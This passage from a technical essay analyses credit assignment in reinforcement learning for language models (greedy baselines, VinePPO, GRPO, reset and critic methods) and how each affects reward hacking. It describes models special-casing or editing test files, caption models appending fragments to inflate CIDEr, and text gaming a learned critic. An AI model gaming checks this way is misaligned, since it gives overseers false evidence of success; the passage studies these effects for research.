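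Nothing in the proof requires $b$ to be close to the true value. Suppose a model chooses between a step that earns 1, with probability 0.6, and a step that earns 0, with probability 0.4. Let the parameter be the model's log-odds in favour of the first step. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.4 for the first step and −0.6 for the second, so the average update is

$$0.6 \times 0.4\,(1-b) + 0.4 \times (-0.6)\,(0-b) = 0.24.$$

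In this example, the average is the same whether the baseline is 0.6 (the correct value), 1 (the greedy value) or 1,000, because the baseline cancels out.

### Where the proof stops

The proof does not cover the greedy value *after* a step, which depends on the step the model took. Write $V^{g}(s,a)$ for the score of the answer that greedy decoding writes after prefix $s$ and step $a$. If a trainer uses this score as the step's credit, the average update at that prefix is

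$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[V^{g}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = \sum_a V^{g}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

This pushes the model towards steps from which *greedy decoding* scores well, as in the earlier choice between the fork and the chain.

Rennie and colleagues described two variants, and only the first uses greedy decoding purely as a baseline. In that variant, TD-SCST, the baseline for each word comes from keeping the sampled words before it and completing the caption greedily from there. The update stays unbiased because the baseline depends only on the prefix and the sampled caption keeps its own final reward.

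In the second, "True SCST", greedy decoding also finishes the caption *after* the sampled word, and that caption's score replaces the final reward. The difference between the two scores is the word's advantage under greedy completion. Rennie and colleagues acknowledged that this biases learning but reduces noise. Neither variant significantly improved captioning further. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took up the idea of valuing each word without a learned critic in *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning*.

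### What the greedy baseline does change

A poor baseline can make individual updates much noisier. In the two-step example, the standard deviation of a single update is about 0.10 with the correct baseline of 0.6, 0.20 with no baseline, and 0.29 with the greedy baseline of 1. The greedy baseline is worse than none here because it gives the more common, successful step a weight of 0, so the model learns only from failures.

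Rennie and colleagues saw a similar effect early in training, when most sampled captions scored below the greedy one and the gradient was especially noisy. Li and colleagues proved that the greedy baseline reduces noise only for single-token answers with two options, when the better option has a probability of at most 0.5. Even then, the baseline has no effect under a pass-or-fail verifier, because greedy decoding picks the failing option, which makes the baseline 0.

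Greedy baselines help more when all answers to a prompt have similar scores far from zero, as often happens with a reward model. If the scores lie between 4 and 6, subtracting a greedy score of 5 removes a large offset unrelated to which answer is better. In a test by Li and colleagues on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ReMax improved the reward but REINFORCE without a baseline did not.

The baseline also determines which samples count as successes. In the pen problem, the flawed verifier accepts any answer containing the number 19. Suppose the model has learned to write "17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with probability 0.6, while it solves the problem honestly with probability 0.1 and makes an honest mistake with probability 0.3. If we treat each kind of answer as a single choice, greedy decoding picks the list, which the verifier accepts, so the baseline is 1.

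| Sampled answer | Probability | Reward | Weight with greedy baseline (1) | Weight with average baseline (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List containing 19 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Honest and correct | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |

With the greedy baseline, the hack gets no credit, and only honest wrong answers produce an update. But the hack still becomes more common. When an update makes wrong answers less probable, most of the lost probability goes to the list because it is already the most common answer. If each kind of answer has its own score in the model's final softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), the average update raises the list's score by 0.18 and the honest correct answer's by only 0.03. The average baseline gives exactly the same two numbers.

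A developer who looked only at the weights in the training log would find no positive weight on any hack and might wrongly conclude that training had stopped reinforcing the hack. If the greedy answer were an honest failure instead, the baseline would be 0 and every sampled hack would get a weight of 1. The hack would be much easier to see in the log, but the average update would be the same if the sampling probabilities were unchanged.

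### How caption models exploited CIDEr

CIDEr counts the short word sequences that a caption shares with the human captions of the same image, and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the collection. It does not check whether the caption is a complete sentence. A fragment such as "in front of a" almost always matches part of some human caption, so adding it to the end of a caption can raise the score.

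Rennie and colleagues had already noticed captions ending in "with a" or "and a" when the reward ignored the marker that ends a caption. They fixed this by counting the marker as a word. A caption that stops after "with a" then doesn't match how human captions end, and the mismatch lowers the reward more than the fragment raises it.

Not everyone included the marker. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, trained two self-critical models and found truncated endings in 46.4 and 43.7 percent of the models' captions. The second model's rate was 72.7 percent on the online test server. One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1, while the models averaged just over 100.

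Reinforcement learning raised the two models' CIDEr scores from 89.8 to 101.8 and from 95.1 to 105.7. Cutting off the bad endings lowered the scores to 96.1 and 100.8, so those endings accounted for nearly half of the apparent gain.

Guo and colleagues then restricted the model during training to word sequences that occur in human captions. This eliminated the bad endings and lowered the second model's CIDEr score from 105.7 to 102.0. In 1,000 comparisons, volunteers preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the original model's 251 times, and rated the rest as equal.

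Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, isolated the cause. They trained each of four pretrained captioning models twice, with and without the end marker in the CIDEr calculation. Leaving it out raised the average test score from 128.9 to 130.9, and about half of the resulting captions ended in fragments. With the fragments removed, the average fell to 127.3, below the score of the models trained with the marker. In a separate test on AoANet, an existing captioning system, omitting the marker added up to 4.1 points, enough to make it look comparable to the following year's best system. Hu and colleagues also surveyed 25 published captioning systems and found from the code that 8 had left the marker out and 12 had included it. They could not check the other 5.

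Versions of CIDEr that ignored the end marker caused the fragments, because a caption often scored higher with a fragment at the end. The greedy baseline could not have made the fragments optimal, since it leaves the average update pointing towards a higher CIDEr score. Hu and colleagues changed only the reward calculation, and this was enough to make the fragments appear or disappear.

The baseline may still have affected how quickly the fragments spread. Luo's results show that training with a less noisy baseline can produce a higher CIDEr score, and some of that increase could come from fragments if the metric doesn't count the end marker. According to Hu and colleagues, Luo's code did count it, so the experiment doesn't test this.

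Optimising a different metric led to a similar failure, without a greedy baseline. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, 2016) estimated the value of each word by averaging the rewards of sampled rollouts, then subtracted a learned baseline. They first optimised SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human captions and largely ignores grammar. The model learned to repeat itself, in one case writing "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus".

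Liu and colleagues kept the training method but changed the reward to an equal mix of SPICE and CIDEr. They compared the resulting model with one trained on a blend of the standard captioning metrics. The model trained on the blend scored higher on all of those metrics, but human raters found 4 percentage points fewer of its captions acceptable.

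## A coding task with gameable tests, worked by hand

The caption models used greedy scores only as a baseline, so they could not change which captions training favoured. The invented example in this section uses greedy scores as credit for a step, with probabilities chosen for easy arithmetic.

A model has to write a program, and the verifier runs a file of tests that the model is able to open. The first step is one of two:

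- With probability 0.3 the model takes step A and reads the test file. It then special-cases the tests with probability $h$, which means that its code returns the expected output for exactly the inputs in the file. Such code passes. Otherwise the code fails.
- With probability 0.7 it takes step B and designs an algorithm. Two more choices follow, and the model solves the task honestly if it gets both right, which happens with probability $q$.

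The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The true reward is 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a special-cased one. The exploit is realistic, since Rogero lists hard-coding answers to automated tests among the ways current AI agents cheat.

### Three versions of the task

The sampled value is the chance of passing, which is $h$ after A and $q$ after B. The greedy value after either step is 1 if the most probable continuation passes and 0 if it fails.

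In the *rare hack* version, $h$ is 0.4 and each choice after B is correct with probability 0.7, so $q$ = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Greedy completion writes the failing code after A, since that has probability 0.6, and makes both choices correctly after B.

In the *common hack* version, $h$ rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes. Greedy completion now passes the tests after either step.

The *trap* version keeps $h$ at 0.6 but makes the honest route harder. After B, the correct first choice has probability 0.45 and the correct second choice has probability 0.9, so $q$ = 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. Greedy completion after B makes the wrong first choice and fails.

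| Version | Sampled value, A minus B | Greedy value, A minus B | Sampled push towards A | Greedy push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hack | 0.4 − 0.49 = −0.09 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.019 | −0.21 |
| Common hack | 0.6 − 0.49 = +0.11 | 1 − 1 = 0 | +0.023 | 0 |
| Trap | 0.6 − 0.405 = +0.195 | 1 − 0 = +1 | +0.041 | +0.21 |

The last two columns give the average update to A's *logit*, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, writes out the rule behind them. When the model takes a step that has probability $P$ and receives credit $C$, the update raises that step's logit in proportion to $(1-P)\,C$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability times $C$. The model takes A in 30 percent of its answers, which raises A's logit by $0.7\,V(A)$ on average, and takes B in the other 70 percent, which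 lowers A's logit by $0.3\,V(B)$. The average is

$$0.3 \times 0.7\,V(A) - 0.7 \times 0.3\,V(B) = 0.21\,\left[V(A) - V(B)\right].$$

The value before the step drops out because it is a baseline.

In the trap version, greedy credit therefore encourages the model to read the test file about five times as strongly as sampled credit does. In the rare hack version, it discourages reading the file about eleven times as strongly. In the common hack version, the verifier's scores slightly favour reading the tests, while greedy credit neither encourages nor discourages it.

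These calculations don't use the true reward, so neither estimator can distinguish a hack from a solution. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general form of this limit in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, the complete training record looks the same as it would if those answers were right, so no monitor that uses only the record can detect the difference.

### The same update from outcomes alone

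Outcome-only training skips the intermediate values and credits the first step with the final reward. Answers that begin with A earn $h$ on average and answers that begin with B earn $q$, so the average update is again $0.21\,(h-q)$. In the trap version this is +0.041, exactly as with sampled values. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that, in general, the exact advantage produces the same expected gradient as the total reward, with close to the lowest possible noise.

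Training on the final reward is much noisier, even in this small example. Suppose both methods subtract the average reward of the trap version, 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.405 = 0.4635. The standard deviation of a single answer's update to A's logit is then about 0.036 with exact sampled values and about 0.23 with the final reward. The final reward adds noise because an answer that begins with A gets a strongly positive or strongly negative weight depending on what the model does later. Outcome-only training therefore needs about 40 times as many answers to estimate the average update equally precisely.

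Training also changes the later choices, so a push towards A does not by itself mean that hacks displace honest solutions. Moya and colleagues track the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks. For outcome-only training with exact gradients, they show that two effects determine whether this share grows. The first is that hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share, which always favours more hacking. The second is how learning to produce correct answers rather than rejected ones shifts the balance between hacks and correct answers, and this can favour either.

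In the trap version the second force works against the hack, because the model quickly learns to avoid the wrong turn after B. If every choice has its own logits, honest successes initially grow about a third faster than hacks under outcome-only training, relative to how common each already is, so the hacked share falls slightly from 39 percent. Under greedy step credit, hacks initially grow five times as fast as honest successes, and the share rises. The share moves in opposite directions even though both kinds of credit push the first step the same way.

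### Immediate credit and summed credit

The greedy numbers in the table are *immediate* credit, which gives each step only the change in greedy value that it causes. *Summed* credit also includes the changes caused by all later steps in the same answer. In the trap version, the greedy value of the bare prompt is 0 because the most probable first step is B, and greedy completion then fails.

An answer that begins with A gains 1 at that step. If the model then special-cases the tests, the value stays at 1. If its code fails, which happens in 40 percent of cases, the value drops back to 0. The changes in value therefore sum to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on average.

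An answer that begins with B gains nothing at that step. With probability 0.45 the model then avoids the wrong turn, and the greedy value rises to 1. In a tenth of those cases the model still fails at the last choice and loses the gain. The average sum is 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405.

The difference is 0.6 − 0.405 = +0.195, which matches the sampled figure. The two must match because the changes add up to the final reward minus the prompt's greedy value. Immediate credit was wrong because it left out an average later loss of 0.4 after A and an average later gain of 0.405 after B.

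Summing also restores all the noise, since the result is the final reward minus a baseline. Schulman and colleagues compromise by weighting a change $l$ steps later by $\lambda^l$, which gives summed credit at $\lambda = 1$ and immediate credit at $\lambda = 0$. For the trap version, the greedy difference between A and B is 1 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.59 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.23 at $\lambda = 0.95$. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 works well here because the answer has only three steps. If the same $\lambda$ were applied to single tokens, a change 100 tokens later would get a weight of less than 1 percent.

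Current methods use both forms. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026) trains diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many rounds. Partway through, the method fills in all the remaining text at once with the model's most probable tokens, scores the result and subtracts that score from the final reward. This is summed credit, with the greedy score only as a baseline. Adding this baseline raised one model's best accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, from 82.4 to 85.2 percent, but lowered its best result on school-level mathematics from 86.1 to 85.0.

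*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses immediate credit, with values from a learned critic instead of greedy rollouts. The model continues a stored prefix for up to 10,000 tokens, and the critic's value at that point replaces the final reward. This is done only on problems where the critic has proved accurate. To check accuracy, they compare the critic's value for a prefix with the average reward of several finished continuations. The method beat GRPO's best score on a set of Olympiad proofs using 2.5 times less computation for generating text, but training stalled early without the accuracy check.

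Greedy values would do badly on such a check. In the trap version, the greedy value is 1 after A, where the average reward is 0.6, and 0 after B, where the average reward is 0.405.

### The threshold

A small change in probability can flip a greedy value while barely changing the sampled value. In the coding task, this happens to the value after A when $h$ rises above one half and special-casing becomes the most probable continuation.

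Exactly at the threshold, the greedy completion can depend on how the hardware rounds. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two candidate words with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499. Rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is processing, can reverse their order and change the greedy completion. In the coding task, such a reversal would switch the greedy value after A between 0 and 1.

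Below the threshold, greedy credit makes the hack harder to notice but doesn't stop the model from learning it. In the rare hack version, greedy credit discourages reading the tests. But once the model has read them, its next choice finishes the answer and receives the real outcome, so special-casing gets full credit every time it occurs. The model reads the tests less often but becomes more likely to exploit them after reading them.

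A short calculation shows which effect comes first. Let $p$ be the probability of A. For very small updates, the two probabilities change together according to

$$\frac{dh}{dp} = -\frac{h^2(1-h)^2}{p\,(1-p)^2}.$$

If $p$ starts at 0.3 and $h$ at 0.4, the probability of special-casing reaches one half when $p$ has fallen to about 0.10. From then on, greedy completion passes after either first step, so the pressure against reading the tests disappears. About one answer in ten still begins by reading the test file, and special-casing keeps becoming more likely in those answers.

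The strong push in the trap version also ends once the model has learned to avoid the wrong turn after B, because greedy completion then starts to pass there too. With very small updates to every choice, the probability of A rises from 0.30 to about 0.36 by that point, compared with 0.31 under exact sampled credit over the same stretch of training. The hacked share rises from 39 to about 43 percent. The damage is modest because the correct choice started at 0.45, close to the threshold at which greedy decoding picks it. If greedy decoding took much longer to find the honest route, the fivefold push would last longer.

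Greedy credit can also favour a hack that the verifier's rewards would discourage, though this has not happened in the example so far. Suppose special-casing takes two choices in a row, each with probability 0.6, so that $h$ = 0.36, and the honest route still contains the trap. The sampled difference is now 0.36 − 0.405 = −0.045, so outcome-only training would move the model away from the test file. But greedy completion still passes after A and fails after B, so the greedy difference is +1, and the estimator creates an incentive to hack that the verifier alone does not provide.

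The threshold therefore applies to each choice separately, not to the hack as a whole. This property of greedy decoding also matters in research on memorised text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that sampling can recover memorised passages that greedy decoding misses.

If real training runs behave like this example and greedy decoding fails on the honest route, immediate greedy credit should hide a hack while only a minority of samples use it. Once the hack becomes the most probable continuation, the credit should abruptly start to magnify it.

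A trained model can behave differently under greedy decoding than under sampling. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle with an editable test file and rewarded them for passing the tests. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated, and then trained with GRPO. It hacked in 96.3 percent of greedy answers and 85.0 percent of sampled ones. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO alone, the rates were almost equal, at 60.7 percent for greedy answers and 60.0 percent for sampled ones. If this model had hacked with probability 0.6 on every puzzle, it would have hacked in nearly every greedy answer, so it probably hacked almost always on some puzzles and rarely on others.

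An abrupt rise in hacking does not by itself confirm the prediction, because outcome-only training can also produce one. Several models that had learned from the contaminated examples started GRPO with a hacking rate near zero and learned the exploit within 100 steps. A fair test would have to run the same task once with greedy credit and once with sampled credit.

### What the example assumes

The arithmetic depends on several simplifications:

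- Each step is a single choice between two options. A real reasoning step contains many tokens, and greedy decoding picks each of them separately.
- The sampled values are exact. With eight rollouts per value, the noise would be about as large as in the pen problem, and larger than the trap version's difference of 0.195.
- Credit enters the update unscaled. GRPO's usual rescaling, which *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes, would divide it by about 0.5 in the trap version, so the outcome-only push would double and the fivefold gap would shrink to about 2.6, unless the trainer rescaled greedy credit as well. The example also leaves out PPO's limit on large changes and any penalty for moving away from the original model.
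- Every choice has its own logits, and there is only one task. In a real network, learning to special-case one problem changes behaviour on others. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and built a simulator that predicts when half of a model's answers will be hacks. The simulator includes effects of one prompt on another. They also found that a model that hacks more before training can take longer to reach that point, so starting probabilities like the 0.3 and 0.4 used here would not be enough to date the change in a real run.

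## VinePPO and later methods that restart from intermediate steps

The coding example treated sampled values as exact, but a real trainer has to estimate them from a limited number of rollouts. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) builds a complete training method on such estimates. It replaces the critic's predictions with average returns from sampled rollouts and keeps the rest of PPO.

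### How VinePPO scores a step

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The trained policy writes eight answers to each problem. The verifier gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
2. A script cuts each answer into steps, for example at line breaks.
3. From every boundary between steps, the same policy samples $K$ continuations to the end, nine by default. Their average score is the estimated value of that prefix.
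4. The value after a step minus the value before it becomes the advantage of every token in the step. For the last step, the answer's own score serves as the value after it.
5. PPO updates the policy on the original answers using these advantages. The continuations serve only to estimate values, so the policy doesn't train on them.

The trained policy samples the completions of its own prefixes, so the policy gradient is unbiased for any number of completions $K$, even 1. In one example, the problem gave $f(x)$ and $g(f(x))$ and asked for $g(4)$. The model set $x = 4$ instead of solving $f(x) = 4$, and that step received an advantage of −0.6. Most steps in the MATH answers that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined had an advantage of about zero.

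The VinePPO paper tested the method on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), using two models, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion). VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations, ahead of PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two methods that train on selected answers without reinforcement learning. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO reached 42.8 percent with DeepSeekMath.

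The rollouts take a lot of compute. With nine rollouts at each of its nine internal boundaries, a ten-step answer needs 81 extra completions, besides those from the bare prompt. On MATH, a training step took 380 seconds instead of PPO's 80 with the smaller model, and 583 instead of 312 with the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one, because it needed far fewer training steps. When Kazemnejad and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, $K$, on the smaller model, nine gave better accuracy than three or one, and also reached a given accuracy sooner. These experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so the time savings may not carry over to models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

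### How badly the critic did

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 rollouts from each of many prefixes and used the averages as reference values. PPO's critic scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in value. But it often gave high values to prefixes from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to prefixes from which the model nearly always succeeded.

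The critic was also poor at comparing steps. Given five next steps from the same prefix, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training, while VinePPO's rollouts usually picked it. The ventilation study had a similar result, with a near-perfect overall correlation but poor rankings within a state. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect the critic had memorised familiar openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed. Rollouts became more accurate towards the end because less of the answer remained to be sampled.

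*Hista and Numca*, a 2026 paper that benchmarks value estimates, supports this criticism. It reports that the critics in standard methods such as PPO degenerate towards a coarse group average, which would give little information about individual steps.

### Errors that remain with real rollouts

With a pass-or-fail verifier, the standard deviation of a value estimated from $K$ rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{K}}.$$

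With nine rollouts and a true value of 0.5, the standard error of a value estimate is about 0.17. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.24. A step that leaves the true value at 0.5 would still receive an advantage of at least a third, positive or negative, about 24 percent of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

The error vanishes when the true value is 0 or 1, which helps explain why VinePPO did well in the comparison with reference values. Between 70 and 90 percent of its estimates fell within 0.05 of the reference, compared with at most about 65 percent for the critic. But the average of nine rollouts can't fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Many of the accurate estimates must therefore have come from prefixes where the outcome was nearly certain.

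Each value estimate also enters the advantages of two adjacent steps with opposite signs, so an estimate that is too low takes credit from the earlier step and gives the same amount to the later one. In one published example, two routine lines that add fractions received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues do not describe either line as meaningfully wrong or insightful, and a single unlucky estimate between them could produce this pattern.

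These errors average out over many answers if the trainer uses every estimate unchanged, but picking the highest of several estimates introduces a bias. Suppose five candidate steps all have a true value of 0.5, and a trainer runs nine rollouts from each. The highest of the five estimates will be about 0.69 on average, well above the step's true value. VinePPO avoids this bias because it scores steps the model has already written, but a method that searches for the best step is subject to it.

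Values also go out of date. Like PPO, VinePPO reuses each batch. It trains on 512 answers twice, in groups of 64, so the policy has already changed 15 times when the last of the 16 updates begins. PPO adjusts for the changed token probabilities but keeps the old advantages. As an exaggerated example, suppose earlier updates have raised the pen model's success on its last step from 0.6 to 0.9. The correct second step now has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, but the stored figure is still 0.24. Stale values therefore delay credit for steps that lead to a newly learned skill or exploit.

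The restart itself can add a smaller error. Zhang notes that feeding a prefix back in as text does not restore the exact internal state the model had while writing it, and recommends repeating identical restarts to measure the resulting noise.

### GRPO averages over shared prefixes

GRPO implicitly computes the same kind of average for individual steps whenever answers in a group begin with the same text. Suppose three of four attempts at the pen problem open with "12 × 6 = 72", and one of those three is correct. The fourth opens with a mistake and fails. The group's average reward is 0.25. Without rescaling, the shared opening therefore receives 0.75 from the correct answer and −0.25 from each of the two incorrect answers that share it.

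The tokens and the prefix before them are identical, so the three contributions are multiples of the same gradient, and the multipliers add up to 0.25. That is 1/12 per answer, which equals 1/3 − 1/4. The 1/3 is the average reward of the answers that share the opening, so it is a three-rollout estimate of the opening's value (the true value is 0.36). The 1/4 estimates the value of the prompt.

In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that GRPO's update equals the update from a method that rewards each token with the average score of all answers sharing the text up to and including that token. They assume that every token in the group counts equally and that the trainer makes one update per batch.

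VinePPO subtracts the value just before the step, whereas GRPO subtracts the prompt's value at every step. Both values are baselines, so the average update favours the same steps, and VinePPO gives the policy no new reason to exploit the verifier. The methods differ mainly in how many rollouts they use to estimate each value. Once an answer's text diverges from all the others in its group, GRPO can evaluate its later steps only by that answer's own score. VinePPO's updates are less noisy, so the policy may learn a rewarded exploit sooner.

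Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO. If a high-scoring answer shares its opening with enough low-scoring ones, the update makes the opening, and therefore the good answer, less likely. Their variant, λ-GRPO, adds a factor that corrects for how many answers share a step. It did better than GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and trained about twice as fast. But the exact policy gradient weights steps by how often the policy takes them, so this kind of correction gives relatively more weight to rare successful steps, including rare hacks.

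### Restarting where the model suspects an error

VinePPO runs rollouts from every step, although most steps barely change the outcome. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* presents two methods that restart from a single prefix per problem. Both sample answers until one fails, cut the failed answer before one of its thoughts, and sample four continuations from there. Unlike VinePPO, they train on the continuations. They apply GRPO within the group of four and leave the shared prefix out of the update. Four ordinary answers sampled from the prompt form a second group.

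Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the thought to restart from at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its failed answer and asks it to identify the first incorrect thought.

A theorem based on conservative policy iteration indicates how much a good choice of prefix could help. Call a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least a fixed threshold, and let $p$ be the share of visited prefixes that are improvable. A perfect detector of improvable prefixes cuts the number of samples required by a factor of $1/p^2$ and raises the guaranteed improvement per round by a factor proportional to $1/p$. If one prefix in ten is improvable, the detector cuts the samples required by a factor of 100 and makes the guaranteed improvement five times as large. The theorem assumes that little can be gained at the other prefixes, and it leaves out the computation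 needed to search for improvable ones.

The model is imperfect at locating errors. The researchers compared the restart points it chose on programming problems with the points where Claude Opus 4.5 located the failure. About half of the restarts came at or before Claude's point, and the rest came too late and kept the error in the prefix. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases when the restart came early enough and 16.3 percent when it came too late.

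The researchers trained two models on 400 Olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. Among the training methods, SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and six with OLMo-3-7B, while RRPO was comparable to GRPO. However, on Olympiad problems, Qwen scored 25.5 percent after SRPO and 26.0 percent before training. Its largest gain was in physics, from 26.6 to 45.5 percent, but the standard deviation across three runs was 11.8 points. In a programming experiment, SRPO learned two to three times as fast as GRPO.

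### What restarting only from failures does to a hack

Both methods restart only from answers that the verifier rejected, which changes the mix of prefixes the model trains on. Every continuation in a restarted group begins from the same prefix, and the verifier determines which ones score higher. The choice of prefix therefore affects how much the model trains from each prefix, but not how continuations within a group compare.

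In the trap version of the coding task, about 22 percent of failed answers began by reading the tests, compared with 30 percent of all answers. If the model always finds the exact error, it practises special-casing in about 22 percent of restarts and the honest route in the rest. Restarting from failures here shifts the extra practice slightly towards honest work, because honest work fails more often.

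But under the same rule, fewer restarts begin from special-cased answers as special-casing becomes more reliable, because fewer of those answers fail. A hack that always passes never triggers a restart, while training on the ordinary answers continues to reinforce it. Asking the model to find its own mistakes can't help then, because the model only reviews rejected answers.

The researchers leave the failed answer out of the ordinary group to keep the samples independent, but this has a small statistical side effect. Removing the first failure leaves too many successes. If the model succeeds half the time, the remaining group of four will have an average success rate of about 62 percent. This changes how much each prompt counts in training, but not the average direction of its update.

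### PROVER lets a judge choose and rollouts decide

PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, starts from successes instead. It applies to groups of eight attempts in which one, two or three succeeded. A second language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have led to the success. The trainer restores the environment to its states just before and just after those turns and runs eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the trainer adds the increase to the GRPO advantage of the tokens in those turns. Otherwise, it leaves their advantage unchanged.

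The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models on household tasks, online shopping and question answering with a search tool. PROVER raised the average score from 54.1 to 59.4 percent for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 60.1 to 64.4 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO did not improve when given the same number of extra rollouts, averaging 53.6 and 59.8 percent. With the 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER generated only 2 to 17 percent more tokens than GRPO.

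The judge's choice of turns mattered. When the researchers picked turns at random, the larger model averaged 59.7 percent, no better than plain GRPO. On the search task, the success rate rose after 19.5 percent of randomly chosen segments and 58.5 to 72.4 percent of those chosen by judges. Chance alone can't explain the judges' figures, because if a segment makes no difference, the second set of eight rollouts will beat the first at most 40 percent of the time.

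Keeping only positive differences adds a bias, which the researchers acknowledge. When a segment leaves the chance of success unchanged at 0.5, its average bonus is about 0.10, although its true advantage is zero. The filter can also give a bonus to a step that the verifier's rewards discourage. In the rare hack version of the coding task, reading the tests has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.463 = −0.063, but PROVER would give it an average bonus of about 0.07 whenever the judge picked it. Even if the judge picked that step in every special-cased answer, though, the bonus would offset only about a third of the ordinary GRPO credit that discourages reading the tests.

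Because PROVER looks for the cause of success, it may also find a successful exploit quickly. If most attempts at a task fail and a few pass by special-casing the tests, reading the test file is the kind of difference the judge is meant to find, and fresh rollouts would confirm that it helps. The instruction to select only actions that deserve reinforcement offers some protection, because a judge that recognised the hack could choose a different action.

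### Estimating value without extra rollouts

Other researchers try to get good value estimates without running continuations from every prefix. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) present POISE, a method that fits a linear formula to predict the chance of success on a prompt from the trained model's own hidden states and its uncertainty about each token. The prediction serves only as a baseline, and each answer still receives its own final reward.

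An answer's baseline must not depend on the answer itself, so it shouldn't be computed from that answer's hidden states, which partly depend on the answer. If the states indicate that an answer is probably correct, for example, the baseline rises and the answer gets less credit for being correct. POISE therefore samples two answers per prompt and computes each one's baseline from the other. When the researchers removed this safeguard, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for PPO with a full critic.

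Across a broader set of 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1 percent with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.8 for DAPO (a refined version of GRPO) and 56.4 for RLOO. Like ReMax's greedy score, POISE's prediction reduces noise without changing which answers training favours on average. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the method to individual tokens. If that version used the prediction made after a step to assign credit to that step, prediction errors would affect which steps training favours.

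Wen and colleagues already take that risk, because their critic's value replaces the final reward on problems where the critic has proved accurate. The critic is the trained model itself, prompted to rate a partial proof between 0 and 1. If an earlier attempt has solved the problem, the prompt includes that solution. Their method scored 20.6 percent on the Olympiad proofs, compared with 18.5 percent for GRPO.

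This result is compatible with VinePPO's findings about critics, because Wen and colleagues' conditions were much easier. The critic in VinePPO had to value every token from the prefix alone, whereas Wen and colleagues ask for a judgment only after up to 10,000 new tokens, often with a solution to compare. When the stretches were shortened to 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6 percent and then fell.

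Averaging over continuations also reduces the critic's error. The critic's direct rating of a prefix differed from the average final reward by 0.21 on average. When Wen and colleagues averaged the critic's values at the points reached by 16 continuations, using the final reward for any that had already ended, the difference fell to 0.065. The advantages of individual continuations had a correlation of only 0.39 with those computed from final rewards, but this understates the critic's accuracy because final rewards partly depend on luck in how each continuation ended.

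Relying on a critic's rating allows a kind of reward hacking that real rollouts prevent, in which text can earn credit by looking promising to the critic even if it doesn't make success more likely. As a partial check, Wen and colleagues run a quarter of the trusted problems to the end and compare the ratings with the final rewards.

### No direct test of reward hacking

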